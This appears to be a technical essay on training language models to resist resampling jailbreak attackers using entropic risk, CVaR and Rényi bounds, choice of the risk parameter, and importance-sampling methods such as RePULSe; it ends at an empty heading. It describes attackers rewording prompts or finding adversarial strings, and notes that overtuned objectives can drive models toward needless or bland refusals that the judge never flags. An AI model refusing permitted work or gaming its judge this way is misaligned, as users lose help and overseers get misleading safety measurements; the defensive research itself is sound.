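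CVaR also has no β to choose, and doubling every cost doubles it. But a tight bound can still be a poor training objective. For a yes-or-no cost, CVaR at level 1/n is constant when the harm rate q is above 1/n, so its gradient is zero on every such prompt. The gradient of attack success at n is also close to zero when q is well above 1/n.

### Rare events and Rényi divergence

Suppose that one completion in a million is harmful and the attacker has 1,000 draws. Attack success is 0.0009995, and the CVaR bound is 0.001. Now give an opponent a KL budget of log 1,000, or 6.91, and let the opponent choose any distribution within it. The highest harm rate p satisfies

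p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = log 1,000,

and the solution is about 0.55. Using the sharper budget of 5.91 lowers it only to 0.48.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm grows slowly, so even huge ratios raise the divergence only modestly. The opponent has made harmful completions 550,000 times as likely, while a real attacker with 1,000 draws can make them at most 1,000 times as likely. For a fixed budget, the harm rate the opponent can reach falls roughly as 1/log(1/q). Training that made harmful completions 1,000 times rarer would divide attack success by about 1,000, but would lower the KL bound only from 0.55 to 0.37.

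The budget is a problem because it has to cover every possible distribution of costs. With a yes-or-no judge, an attacker who picks at random among completions with the same verdict moves the distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.006 in this example. A budget of exactly that size would give the correct attack success, but the size depends on q, which changes during training and which a developer does not know in advance. If the developer did know q, the formula 1 − (1 − q)^n would give attack success directly.

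Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, explain why the KL formula does not suit rare events. It relates an exponential average under one distribution to an ordinary average under the other. For a rare event, relative error is what matters, so a useful bound should relate the logarithm of its probability under one distribution to the logarithm of its probability under the other. They obtain such bounds by replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which measures the size of a power of the density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm. In terms of harm, their upper bound for an order α above 1 is

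harm rate under ν ≤ q^(1 − 1/α) × (E[(ν/π)^α])^(1/α).

As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence. As α grows, it depends increasingly on the largest value of the density ratio, and the extreme case is the bound on that ratio that leads to CVaR. For the best-of-n distribution, Mroueh's results imply that E[(ν/π)^α] is at most n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1). The table compares the resulting bounds for 1,000 draws.

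| Limit on the changed distribution | Bound when q is 1 in a million | Bound when q is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at most 6.91 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence at most 5.91 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.022 | 0.0007 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.0016 | 0.000003 |
| Density ratio at most 1,000 (CVaR) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| True attack success | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Atar and colleagues also prove a version for exponential costs, which bounds the entropic risk under a changed distribution by the entropic risk under the original one at a larger β, plus a Rényi divergence term. A developer who trains with more risk aversion than seems necessary therefore gets some protection for the tail of a changed distribution, whereas the KL formula bounds only its mean.

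Later work made these bounds easier to use. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, show how to build a set of alternative distributions with a chosen kind of tail. They find that KL bounds are tighter for ordinary events and Rényi bounds are tighter for sufficiently rare ones, and recommend computing both and taking the smaller. In one application, they fitted a distribution to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which had failed early. The fitted model gave an average failure rate of 0.00153 per charging cycle, and their bound for alternatives with more early failures was 0.00194. The KL method could not give a bound because the exponential average of the failure rate was infinite.

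*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) bounds how fast the logarithm of an event's probability can change as a model's parameters change. One calculation covers every event above a chosen probability, without a separate simulation for each. For a language model, such a bound could limit how much a small fine-tuning step might raise the probability of any harmful behaviour above that probability, including behaviours nobody has thought to test for. Computing the bound for billions of parameters would be harder than for the simple distributions in the paper's examples.

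### Prompts outside the distribution

All these guarantees require absolute continuity, which means the model must assign nonzero probability to every completion that the changed distribution can produce. Otherwise, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Hansen and colleagues consider the requirement reasonable for a decision-maker worried about subtle errors, because it excludes alternatives that could be detected with certainty from a finite amount of data.

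On a fixed prompt, language models meet the condition almost automatically. Unless the developer truncates the sampling, every possible next token has nonzero probability, and so does every completion up to the length limit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites one advantage of KL constraints: an outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible. This advantage is small when the base policy makes almost nothing impossible. The same paper warns that a KL constraint can be weak in unprecedented situations, where an agent may be able to pursue a simple reward-maximising policy without violating the constraint.

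An attacker can move the distribution much more easily by changing the prompt than by resampling. Suppose an attacker finds a rewording that raises the harm rate from one in a million to 99%. If we treat the result as a changed distribution over completions of the original prompt, its KL divergence from the original distribution is at least 13.6. Resampling the original prompt would need more than 800,000 draws to move the distribution that far, since n draws allow a divergence of at most log n. With the new prompt, one draw is usually enough. The variational formula still holds, but for costs between 0 and 1 it is informative only when the divergence is below β. The formula assumes an imaginary opponent who is penalised for divergence, but nothing penalises an attacker who optimises prompts at the same rate.

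Per-prompt and pooled entropic risk differ in what the opponent in this game can change. In the per-prompt objective, the opponent receives a prompt drawn from the developer's distribution and can change only the completions, as a resampling attacker does. In the pooled objective, the opponent can also change the prompts, under the same penalty, so it can favor prompts that lead to harm. The objective with a second parameter γ weights the penalty by 1/γ for changing the distribution of prompts and by 1/β for changing the completions.

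Even the pooled objective protects only against reweighting of prompts already in the developer's distribution. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, a KL limit around a finite set of data points admits only distributions on those same points. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) treats this as a serious defect because it leaves out too many relevant alternatives. For example, a string of odd characters that an attacker finds by automated search after the training set was assembled has zero probability in that set, so no value of β covers it.

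The natural fix is to include more prompts in the distribution. Dupuis, James and Petersen handled a similar problem in control the same way. In a continuous-time system, any error in the engineer's estimate of the noise strength makes the KL divergence between the design model and the true system infinite. They keep the risk-sensitive criterion but replace the design model with a broader one that has a finite divergence from each system the engineer wants to cover. The equivalent for a language model is a generator that gives some probability to every prompt an attacker might send.

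Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They observe that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests rewritten in the past tense or translated into another language, and attribute this to training sets that cover the distribution of prompts poorly. They use a diffusion language model to approximate the joint distribution of prompts and responses, generate varied and likely examples from it, and combine these with adversarial training. The resulting models were substantially more robust than those from earlier methods. This supports widening the distribution of prompts, but the method does not use entropic risk, and attackers also send unlikely prompts.

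Another option is to change the measure of distance. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) motivates robust training by the differences between training and deployment in prompts, annotators and users. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes robust versions of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In these versions, the uncertain distribution covers prompts as well as responses. A KL limit again only reweights the existing examples, but a Wasserstein limit, which measures how far probability has to move, also admits new examples near the old ones. How useful this is depends on how "near" is defined. Two prompts that differ by a few characters can have opposite effects on a model, while a request and its translation may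 share no words. The same survey warns that the chosen distance may not match human judgements of similarity, and that a more conservative model can be less useful on average.

Wider coverage also weakens the guarantee for each prompt. Suppose a generator produces a million equally likely prompts. An attacker who picks the worst one makes it a million times as likely, and keeping the best of 1,000 completions can multiply the probability of a harmful one by up to 1,000, so the density ratio can reach a billion. To guarantee from the average over the generator's prompts alone that this attacker succeeds at most 1% of the time, a developer would need an average harm rate of one in 100 billion. The KL version is no better. Its divergence can reach 13.8 for the choice of prompt and 5.9 for the choice of completion, so for costs between 0 and 1 the bound guarantees nothing unless β exceeds 19.7.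 At that value, a harmful completion has more than 300 million times the weight of a harmless one.

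## Choosing the risk parameter

The guarantees for entropic risk hold for every positive β, so they don't show which value to use. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) interprets β as a measure of risk tolerance. An investor can choose β by asking which gambles feel acceptable, but a developer needs to start from something observable. The best candidate is the number of attempts an attacker will make. How to convert that number to β depends on whether harm is graded or yes-or-no.

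### Matching an attack budget

With a yes-or-no judge, per-prompt entropic risk is attack success averaged over attempt budgets that follow a log-series distribution. A developer can therefore choose β to fit that distribution to the expected attacker. The distribution's mean is (e^β − 1)/β, which is about 29 attempts at β = 5 and about 1,000 at β = 9.12. If the mean matches a budget of n attempts, a nearly safe prompt gets the same weight as it would if the objective were attack success within n attempts.

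A simpler rule sets β = log n, so that the weights on different budgets start to drop quickly at about n. Matching the median instead requires β ≈ 2(log n + 0.577), because the sum of 1/k for k up to n, which is about log n + 0.577, must equal half of β. A fourth option is to choose the β that makes the upper bound on attack success as tight as possible. This bound is the entropic risk divided by the weight on budgets of n or more, and for nearly safe prompts it is tightest at β ≈ log n + 0.83.

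The table compares the four rules for a budget of 1,000. Its last column shows the highest harm rate at which the bound guarantees an attack success of at most 1%, if every prompt has the same harm rate.

| Rule | β | Mean budget | Weight on budgets of 1,000 or more | Harm rate needed for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = log n | 6.91 | 145 | 3% | 2.2 in a million |
| Tightest bound | 7.74 | 297 | 8% | 2.8 in a million |
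| Mean equals n | 9.12 | 1,000 | 19% | 1.9 in a million |
| Median equals n | 14.97 | 212,000 | 50% | 0.02 in a million |

The required harm rate is 10 in a million, so even the tightest bound is about 3.6 times too strict. The median rule is 400 times too strict because half its weight is on budgets above 1,000, some in the millions.

A rule should also rank models correctly. In the earlier pair, one model has harm rates of 0.1 and 0 on two prompts, and the other has 0.01 on both. The second model becomes more dangerous at 69 attempts. The mean rule wrongly ranks the first as more dangerous for budgets from 69 to 119, the tightest-bound rule from 69 to 348, and the log rule from 69 to 800. The median rule wrongly ranks the second as more dangerous for budgets from 16 to 68. One pair of models is weak evidence, but the mean rule looks like a reasonable default. Its β also changes little if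 the budget estimate is wrong, rising only from 9.1 to 11.7 if the true budget is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

### Entropic value at risk

For graded harm, the expected worst of n draws is at most (log n)/β plus the entropic risk. Raising β shrinks the first term and increases the second. The smallest value of the sum is

min over β > 0 of (1/β)(log n + log E[exp(βC)]).

This quantity is the *entropic value at risk* (EVaR) at level 1/n, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2011. By the variational formula, it is also the highest expected cost that an opponent can reach with a distribution whose KL divergence from the model is at most log n. It is therefore never lower than CVaR at the same level.

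*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) prefers EVaR to entropic risk for two reasons. Entropic risk depends on the scale of the rewards, and its parameter is hard to interpret or to relate to standard measures such as CVaR. Doubling every cost simply doubles EVaR and halves the best β, so the arbitrary unit of harm no longer matters. (Uneven rescaling still does.)

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives a condition on the tilted distribution:

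KL(π_β ‖ π) = log n.

So the developer raises β until the tilted distribution is log n away from the model. In the earlier example with costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, β = 5 suits an attacker with about five draws and β = 10 suits one with about 68. For normally distributed costs the divergence is β²σ²/2, and the best value is

β = √(2 log n)/σ.

For 1,000 draws, the best β is 3.72 for the earlier Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1 and 7.43 for the one with 0.5. It depends on the policy and rises during training if the spread of costs shrinks. Doubling or halving the best β widens the gap between the mean cost and the bound by only 25%.

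A developer can find the best β by trying a grid of values. *RASR* (2022) bounds the resulting error for rewards. Restated for costs, the bound is log n times the difference between the reciprocals of neighbouring values of β. With n = 1,000 draws, about 60 values are enough to cover the range from 2 to 20 with an error of at most 0.05. In a planning problem, each β has its own optimal policy, but a developer can evaluate a given language model at every β in the grid using one batch of scored completions.

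The method stops giving a useful bound when scores have a cap and the worst completions are common enough. In the example with three costs, the fully harmful completion has a probability of 1%, so the tilted distribution is at most log 100 from the model in KL divergence. For 100 draws or more, the best β is therefore infinite and the bound is 1, the highest possible cost. The same happens for n draws with a yes-or-no judge when the harm rate is at least 1/n. At lower harm rates, the best β is finite but rises as the model gets safer. For 1,000 draws, it is 14.0 at a harm rate of one in a million and 20.2 at one in a billion, but the bound is still the very loose KL bound. EVaR is therefore a poor guide for yes-or-no verdicts and more useful for graded scores with a wide range.

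If an attacker needs a completion with cost at least c, the probability of getting one in n draws is at most n exp(−βc) E[exp(βC)]. This bound is tightest when the mean cost under the tilted distribution equals c, which for normal costs means β = (c − μ)/σ². The best β doesn't depend on n. For the Gaussian policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 5 gives β = 5. The bound for 1,000 draws is then 0.37%, and the true probability is 0.03%.

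### Calibrating by detection errors

Economists who use the same objective to express doubt about a model also have to decide how much doubt to allow. Hansen and Sargent note in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that the axioms of decision theory don't settle this. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010), they propose using *detection-error probabilities* to keep the amount of doubt plausible.

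QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, explains the calculation. An analyst has T observations, which come either from the trusted model or from the worst-case alternative that a given penalty implies, and picks whichever makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability p is the average of the two error rates. At p = 0.5 the models are indistinguishable. When p is small, the data would easily reject the alternative, so there is less reason to fear it. If the alternative shifts the mean of a standard normal shock by w, then

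p = Φ(−|w|√T/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The lecture applies this to 235 quarters of American consumption data. A detection-error probability of 10% corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 34 if consumption follows a random walk, and 168 if it tends to return to a trend. Because the same probability can correspond to such different coefficients, the lecture recommends holding p or the divergence fixed when comparing models. By the same reasoning, a developer with graded harm scores should recompute β for each new model instead of reusing the previous model's value.

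*Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) also uses a target detection-error probability, but applies it to every model in a neighbourhood of the trusted one, without reference to a particular decision. Its rationale is that diagnostics and better modelling should deal with large deviations, while robustness should protect against small ones that are hard to detect. Economists have also used the method to test explanations. Djeutem and Kasa (2012) describe how Lewis and Whiteman used it to judge whether the doubts needed to explain volatile stock prices were plausible.

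The method gives values of β that are far too small when applied directly to a resampling attacker. Tilting normally distributed costs shifts their mean by βσ standard deviations, so the detection-error probability after T logged completions is p = Φ(−βσ√T/2). With σ = 1 and a target of 10%, β would be 0.08 for 1,000 completions and 0.0026 for a million. The appropriate β for an attacker with 1,000 draws is 3.72, which gives a detection-error probability of 3% after a single completion, so a developer following this rule would dismiss that attacker as implausible.

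Detection-error probabilities make sense for choosing the risk parameter when the errors have been in the data all along, as with a reward model that slightly misjudges harm, but not when an attacker deliberately changes behaviour. In adversarial resampling, the shifted distribution never appears in the developer's logs. The attacker samples from the model's own distribution and selects among the completions in private, so the logged completions for any given prompt look exactly as they should. Past data also can't rule out an attacker who has not yet started.

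An attacker's repeated requests leave a trace, so the division between diagnostics and insurance applies well here. Monitoring can stop conspicuous attackers, and training then has to protect against as many attempts as someone can make before being stopped.

Hansen and Sargent also recommend looking at the worst-case distribution. A developer can do this by resampling scored completions with weights exp(βC) and reading the results. If most are harmless texts that the judge scored wrongly, β is too high for that judge.

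### Who sets the attack budget

Suppose that monitoring closes an account with probability d after each failed attempt. The attacker then succeeds before the account closes with probability

q/(q + d − qd).

If d is 1%, an account lasts about 100 attempts, and a harm rate of one in 1,000 gives the attacker a 9% chance of success. With 50 accounts, the budget is about 5,000 attempts and the chance is 99%. Under the mean rule, the extra accounts raise β from 6.5 to 10.9. The appropriate β therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, which the developer can influence, though not through training.

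The budget also depends on whether attackers can share a success and how many successes the harm requires. Instructions for a weapon can be copied, so one success may serve everyone who wants them, and n should then count all attackers' attempts together. If 10,000 people make 20 attempts each, the budget is 200,000 and the mean rule gives β = 14.9. Other harms require several successes. An attacker who needs three harmful completions of the same prompt must make almost four times as many attempts for an even chance as one who needs a single completion. The equivalent single-success budget is therefore about a quarter as large, which lowers β by about 1.4.

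Rate limits reduce nq by lowering n, the number of attempts, whereas training lowers q, the harm rate. When nq is small, halving n reduces attack success as much as halving q, and needs no retraining. But the limit has to apply to the attacker's total across accounts, and a strict one also restricts legitimate heavy users. Once a developer has released a model's weights, only the attacker's computing power limits n.

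### Breakdown at large β

Control theorists found that some problems have a hard upper limit on β. Suppose that a disturbance z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and costs z². Then

E[exp(βz²)] = 1/√(1 − 2βσ²)

for β below 1/(2σ²), and the expectation is infinite for any larger value. With σ = 1, the mean cost is 1, while the entropic risk is 2.0 at β = 0.4, 4.0 at β = 0.49 and infinite at β = 0.5.

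Beyond some value of the risk parameter β, the cost is infinite for every policy, because a controller can't cancel noise that has yet to arrive (*Linear exponential quadratic regulator*, Stanford University lecture slides). Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, calls this "neurotic breakdown" and defines it as the optimal cost being finite at one value of the risk parameter and infinite at a larger one. It arises in the linear-quadratic setting that Jacobson introduced and Whittle (1981) generalised in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the exact condition for that setting: the objective is undefined once 1/(βσ²) falls below the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how strongly the noise can raise the cost.

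Performance can suffer well before that point. In *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints*, Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2021) simulated a flying robot in wind. In one experiment, breakdown occurred at a risk parameter of about 0.0013. In another, the exponential controller kept the robot's deviations smallest at about 0.006. Deviations and control effort both increased above that value and were excessively large at 0.01, near breakdown.

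When harm scores lie between 0 and 1, E[exp(βC)] is at most e^β, so the objective stays finite. Too large a β can still cause problems, especially by making the model less helpful. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question harmfully once in 10,000 completions and can avoid this only by refusing the question, which carries a penalty of 0.05 in units of harm. Refusing lowers the prompt's entropic risk by 0.003 at β = 5, 0.07 at β = 9.12 and 0.39 at β = 15, so the objective favors answering at β = 5 and refusing at the two higher values. Refusing is sensible against 1,000 attempts, which would succeed 9.5% of the time, but not against 29, which would succeed 0.3% of the time. Overestimating the attacker's budget can therefore lead to refusals that prevent little harm.

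The judge's false positives set another limit. With a false-positive rate of ε, the weight of a perfectly safe prompt in training is

(e^β − 1)/(β(1 + ε(e^β − 1))).

Biroli found a 1.4% error rate for one judge on the hardest prompts. At that rate, a safe prompt's weight is 9.6 at β = 5, peaks at about 10 near β = 6, and falls to 7.8 at β = 9.12. With an error-free judge, the weight at β = 9.12 would be 1,000. Raising β above 6 with the 1.4% judge only makes the objective less sensitive to real harm on nearly safe prompts. With an error rate of 0.1%, the weight peaks near β = 9. A developer who wants to defend against 1,000 attempts may therefore need a better judge before a larger β helps.

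### A fixed value, a schedule or a constraint

With a yes-or-no judge, a fixed β has a stable meaning, because the log-series distribution of budgets doesn't depend on the model. But early in training, when many prompts still have high harm rates, a large β gives those prompts little weight, so they improve slowly. A schedule could start with a small β and raise it as harm rates fall. For example, keeping e^β near the reciprocal of the typical harm rate gives β = 2.3 at 10% and 4.6 at 1%. The developer would stop raising β at the value that matches the budget.

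For graded harm, the EVaR condition gives a more principled schedule for β. The developer alternates between improving the policy at the current β and resetting β so that the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the model is again log n. If the calculations are exact, both steps lower the same upper bound on the expected harm of the worst of n draws. When β is estimated from sampled completions, it will be unreliable if the batch contains few of the most harmful ones.

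Constraining risk removes β from the objective. Tsiamis and colleagues minimise the ordinary expected cost subject to a limit on the *predictive variance*, which measures how far each step's cost departs from its forecast. A multiplier μ weights risk in the objective. Raising μ never increases the risk and never lowers the average cost, so they can find the right value by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Under standard conditions, the resulting controller is stable for every μ if it observes the full state or the noise is Gaussian. This makes it much easier to tune than the exponential controller.

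The equivalent for a language model is to maximise helpfulness subject to an attack success at n of at most, say, 1%. Both numbers are easy to interpret, and the multiplier is adjusted during training, so it doesn't depend on a guess about how to trade harm against helpfulness. But the gradient of attack success at 1,000 nearly vanishes on prompts with high harm rates, so training may never lower those rates enough to meet the constraint. The constraint may also be impossible to satisfy, because the judge's false positives can keep measured attack success above 1% even for a perfectly safe model. A multiplier that rises while the constraint is violated would then rise indefinitely, and could push the model towards bland refusals that the judge never flags.

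Because of these problems, it may be better to combine the methods when harm is yes-or-no. The developer fixes β by the mean rule, trains on per-prompt entropic risk, and adjusts the weight of the risk term relative to helpfulness until attack success meets the target. Attack success is measured separately, with a more accurate judge. Changing the budget would still require retraining, unless the model took the risk level as an input.

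## Finding rare harmful completions during training

After choosing an objective and a value of β, a developer still has to estimate the objective's gradient from sampled completions, which is difficult when harm is rare. If one in 10,000 completions is harmful, an attacker with 1,000 draws succeeds 9.5% of the time, which is worth preventing. But a training step that samples 8 completions of the prompt has only a 1 − 0.9999^8, or 0.08%, chance of including a harmful one. With 64 completions the chance is 0.64%, and the step would need 1,000 to reach the attacker's 9.5%.

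In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain that an ordinary update directly lowers the probability of a harmful completion only if the model has just sampled it. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because other completions become more likely or because the model generalises from similar completions. As training succeeds, the model samples harmful completions less often, so direct updates become rarer.

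### A sample with no harm in it

If a yes-or-no judge passes every sampled completion of a prompt, every cost C is 0. The sample average of exp(βC) is then 1, and the estimated entropic risk is (1/β) log 1 = 0 for every β. Each completion's penalty is also 0, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A larger β can't help, because it only changes the weight of harmful completions and the sample has none.

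Samples that do contain harm don't fully make up for this. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

E[log(sample average of exp(βC))] ≤ log E[exp(βC)].

The estimated entropic risk is therefore too low on average unless the cost is constant, as Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) show in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*. The table gives the error for 64 completions and a harm rate of one in 10,000.

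| β | True entropic risk | Average estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.0029 | 0.0015 | 48% |
| 9.12 | 0.071 | 0.0035 | 95% |
| 14.97 | 0.385 | 0.0046 | 99% |

The gradient has a similar problem. To compute a completion's penalty, the training program divides exp(βC) by its average over the sample. In a sample of m completions, that average is at least exp(βC)/m, so the resulting weight can't exceed m. At β = 9.12, a harmful completion of this prompt should receive a penalty of about 520, but it receives about 7 if it appears once among 64 completions. Harmful completions of a prompt with a 10% harm rate still receive roughly the correct penalty of 1.1, so most of the intended emphasis on nearly safe prompts is lost.

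With 64 completions per prompt, raising β far above log 64, or about 4.2, has little effect beyond shrinking the whole update. Applied to harm, the result of Tajwar and colleagues for correct answers implies that at very large β the average update targets attack success only for budgets of n = 1 to 64 draws, with weights proportional to 1/n. A developer who sets β for an attacker with 1,000 draws may therefore be training against one with a few dozen.

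Removing the logarithm would remove the bias, since a sample average of exp(βC) is correct on average. But with a yes-or-no judge, it would also make training risk-neutral again.

### Correcting the estimate

For large samples, the bias has a standard approximation. The estimated entropic risk falls short by about

Var(exp(βC)) / (2βm E[exp(βC)]²).

For 64 completions whose costs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives 0.013 at β = 1, a small correction to the entropic risk of 0.5. At β = 3.72, the value that suits an attacker with 1,000 draws, it gives about 2,100, although the true entropic risk is only 1.86. The approximation holds only when m is much larger than exp(β²σ²), which is about a million at β = 3.72.

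Sadana and colleagues propose a correction that works with smaller samples. They fit a distribution to the observed losses, draw many artificial samples of the same size from it, and measure how far the estimate from each sample falls below the fitted distribution's entropic risk. They then add the median shortfall to the original estimate. A maximum-likelihood fit represents most of the data well but the tail poorly, and the corrected estimate was still too low. They therefore developed two other fits. One splits the data into bins and matches how the estimated entropic risk varies from bin to bin. The other matches the largest loss in each bin and tends to overestimate the risk.

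In one of their tests, a decision-maker chooses among three projects whose losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity. At β = 3 and with 10,000 observations, most existing estimators ranked the third project best because they missed too much of its tail. The corrected estimates ranked the first project best, which was right. A developer who compares two models by estimated entropic risk could make the same mistake and pick the model whose worst completions happened not to be sampled.

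Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, address the bias during language-model training. They show that with m samples per update, training on an estimated entropic risk settles at an error of order 1/m that further training doesn't remove. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the bias, updates it faster than the policy, and subtracts it from each gradient. This reduces the remaining bias to order 1/m² without extra samples. In a small simulated game with 15 samples per update, the squared error fell from about 10^(−4) to 2 × 10^(−6). With about 130 samples, the correction gave almost no advantage because random noise affected the error more than bias did.

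None of these corrections helps when every completion sampled for a prompt is judged harmless. The sample variance is then zero, so the variance-based correction is too, and a distribution fitted to scores that are all zero has no tail. Graded scores make extrapolation possible. Even then, the correction of Sadana and colleagues improves the risk estimate but doesn't identify the unsampled completions whose probability should fall.

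### Searching instead of waiting

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for handling rare events. It draws samples from a different distribution, the *proposal*, under which the event is common, and multiplies each observation by the ratio of its original probability to its probability under the proposal. The weighted average remains correct and may need far fewer samples.

Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to estimate such probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one to four layers. Outputs were deterministic, so the rare event was drawing a random prompt that made the model produce a particular token, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.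 Their importance samplers weighted prompts by an exponential of the target token's score, much as the tilted distribution weights completions by exp(βC). These samplers usually beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, and both beat plain sampling.

Importance sampling needs examples of the behaviour. If the search finds no prompt that triggers it, the estimate will usually be zero, just as in plain sampling. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolating from activations, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this approach with another activation-based method.

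### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues apply importance sampling to training. Their method, RePULSe, learns a proposal that produces low-reward completions and then lowers the probability of those completions under the model. If C is minus the reward, the proposal's target is the tilted distribution π_β, which is proportional to π(y | x) exp(βC). The target changes as the model learns, and it favours bad completions that the current model is still fairly likely to produce. If one in 10,000 of the model's completions is harmful, and C is 1 for harmful completions and 0 for the rest, then 48% of completions drawn from the target at β = 9.12 would be harmful. Eight draws from the target would include at least one harmful completion 99.4% of the time, compared with 0.08% for eight draws from the model.

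Nobody can sample from this target directly, so RePULSe trains a second language model g, the proposal, to approximate it. Each training step has four parts:

1. The proposal writes several completions of each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each completion receives the weight π(y | x) exp(βC)/g(y | x), and the program rescales the weights for each prompt so that they add up to 1. This corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target, though rescaling leaves some bias in small samples.
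3. The program uses the weighted completions to bring the proposal closer to the target.
4. The model writes completions of its own, and the program updates it with both sets.

The last update combines two losses. A *reward loss* is ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own completions, and a *suppression loss* lowers the log-probability of the weighted completions from the proposal. In terms of cost, the program steps against

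E_π[(C − b) ∇ log π(y | x)] + α E_{π_β}[∇ log π(y | x)],

averaged over prompts, where b is a baseline that reduces noise and α sets the strength of the suppression loss.

Zhao and colleagues train the proposal by minimising KL(π_β ‖ g), which is large if the proposal misses any sizeable part of the target. The reverse divergence, KL(g ‖ π_β), would let the proposal settle on a single kind of bad completion. With a simple version of their loss, if all the proposal's completions of a prompt happened to be identical, the update made that completion even more likely, and the proposal could collapse onto it. The version they used subtracts a term that cancels the update in this case.

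RePULSe samples completions from two models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep comparisons fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the model as the other methods.

### The objective behind the two losses

The term that α multiplies is β times the gradient of entropic risk. With exact sampling, RePULSe therefore minimises

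E[C] + α E_x[log E[exp(βC)]],

plus the usual KL penalty. This is the mean cost plus αβ times the per-prompt entropic risk. Zhao and colleagues usually got their best results with α between 0.1 and 0.2 and β between 5 and 30, so the entropic risk had between half and six times the weight of the mean cost.

The mean cost also fixes a problem with the entropic gradient. In the earlier example with costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, training on entropic risk alone at β = 10 made the partly useful completion more likely. Adding the mean cost, with α = 0.1, gives that completion a penalty of about 0.41, so its probability falls. Zhao and colleagues saw a worse form of this problem with a different suppression loss, which compared each low-reward completion with the average of the others. That loss made the least bad of them more likely, and the model quickly learned to write bad completions that were not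 quite the worst.

In an appendix, they work out what happens if the model serves as its own proposal. The suppression loss is then equivalent, on average, to subtracting

α exp(βC)/E[exp(βC)]

from the reward of each completion, where the denominator is specific to the prompt. They use this result to motivate a simpler baseline that drops the denominator and subtracts α exp(βC). The comparisons in the paper therefore separate the objective from the method of sampling.

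| Method | Objective, apart from the KL penalty | Source of the low-reward completions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed reward | E[C] + α E[exp(βC)] | The model |
| Model as its own proposal | E[C] + α E_x[log E[exp(βC)]] | The model |
| RePULSe | E[C] + α E_x[log E[exp(βC)]] | The learned proposal |

The transformed reward is the closest direct test of exponential utility. Using the model as its own proposal tests per-prompt entropic risk with ordinary sampling. RePULSe has the same objective as this second method, so any advantage over it must come from sampling.

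The transformed reward worked best with β between 0.3 and 1, far below the values that suited RePULSe, probably because its exponentials grow so quickly with β. A completion with a reward of −5 contributes exp(5), or about 148, at β = 1 and about 70 billion at β = 5, where it would outweigh everything else in the batch. RePULSe's weights for a prompt always add up to 1, which keeps the update bounded.

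### A test with two-token completions

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with completions of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted a completion as bad if it contained any token from a fixed list, mostly swear words. Because the completions were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one.

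Standard reinforcement learning lowered the probability of bad completions quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower final level, with almost the same average reward. This is what we would expect if the standard methods stopped improving because they no longer sampled bad completions. Zhao and colleagues also added a strong KL penalty (λ = 10) and compared RePULSe against transformed rewards over three seeds. RePULSe again reached lower probabilities of bad completions, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

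Without a KL penalty, the trained model's typical completions were "member member" and "contributor contributor". With the penalty, the completions in the toy test were much more varied. Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetitive completions to a quirk of the classifier and the missing penalty, but the suppression loss may also have contributed. *SPS* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect" in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely sequence concentrates probability on the most likely one. If the model were a single softmax over whole completions, a gradient step against one completion would raise the score of every other completion in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely completion would gain most.

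### Two larger settings

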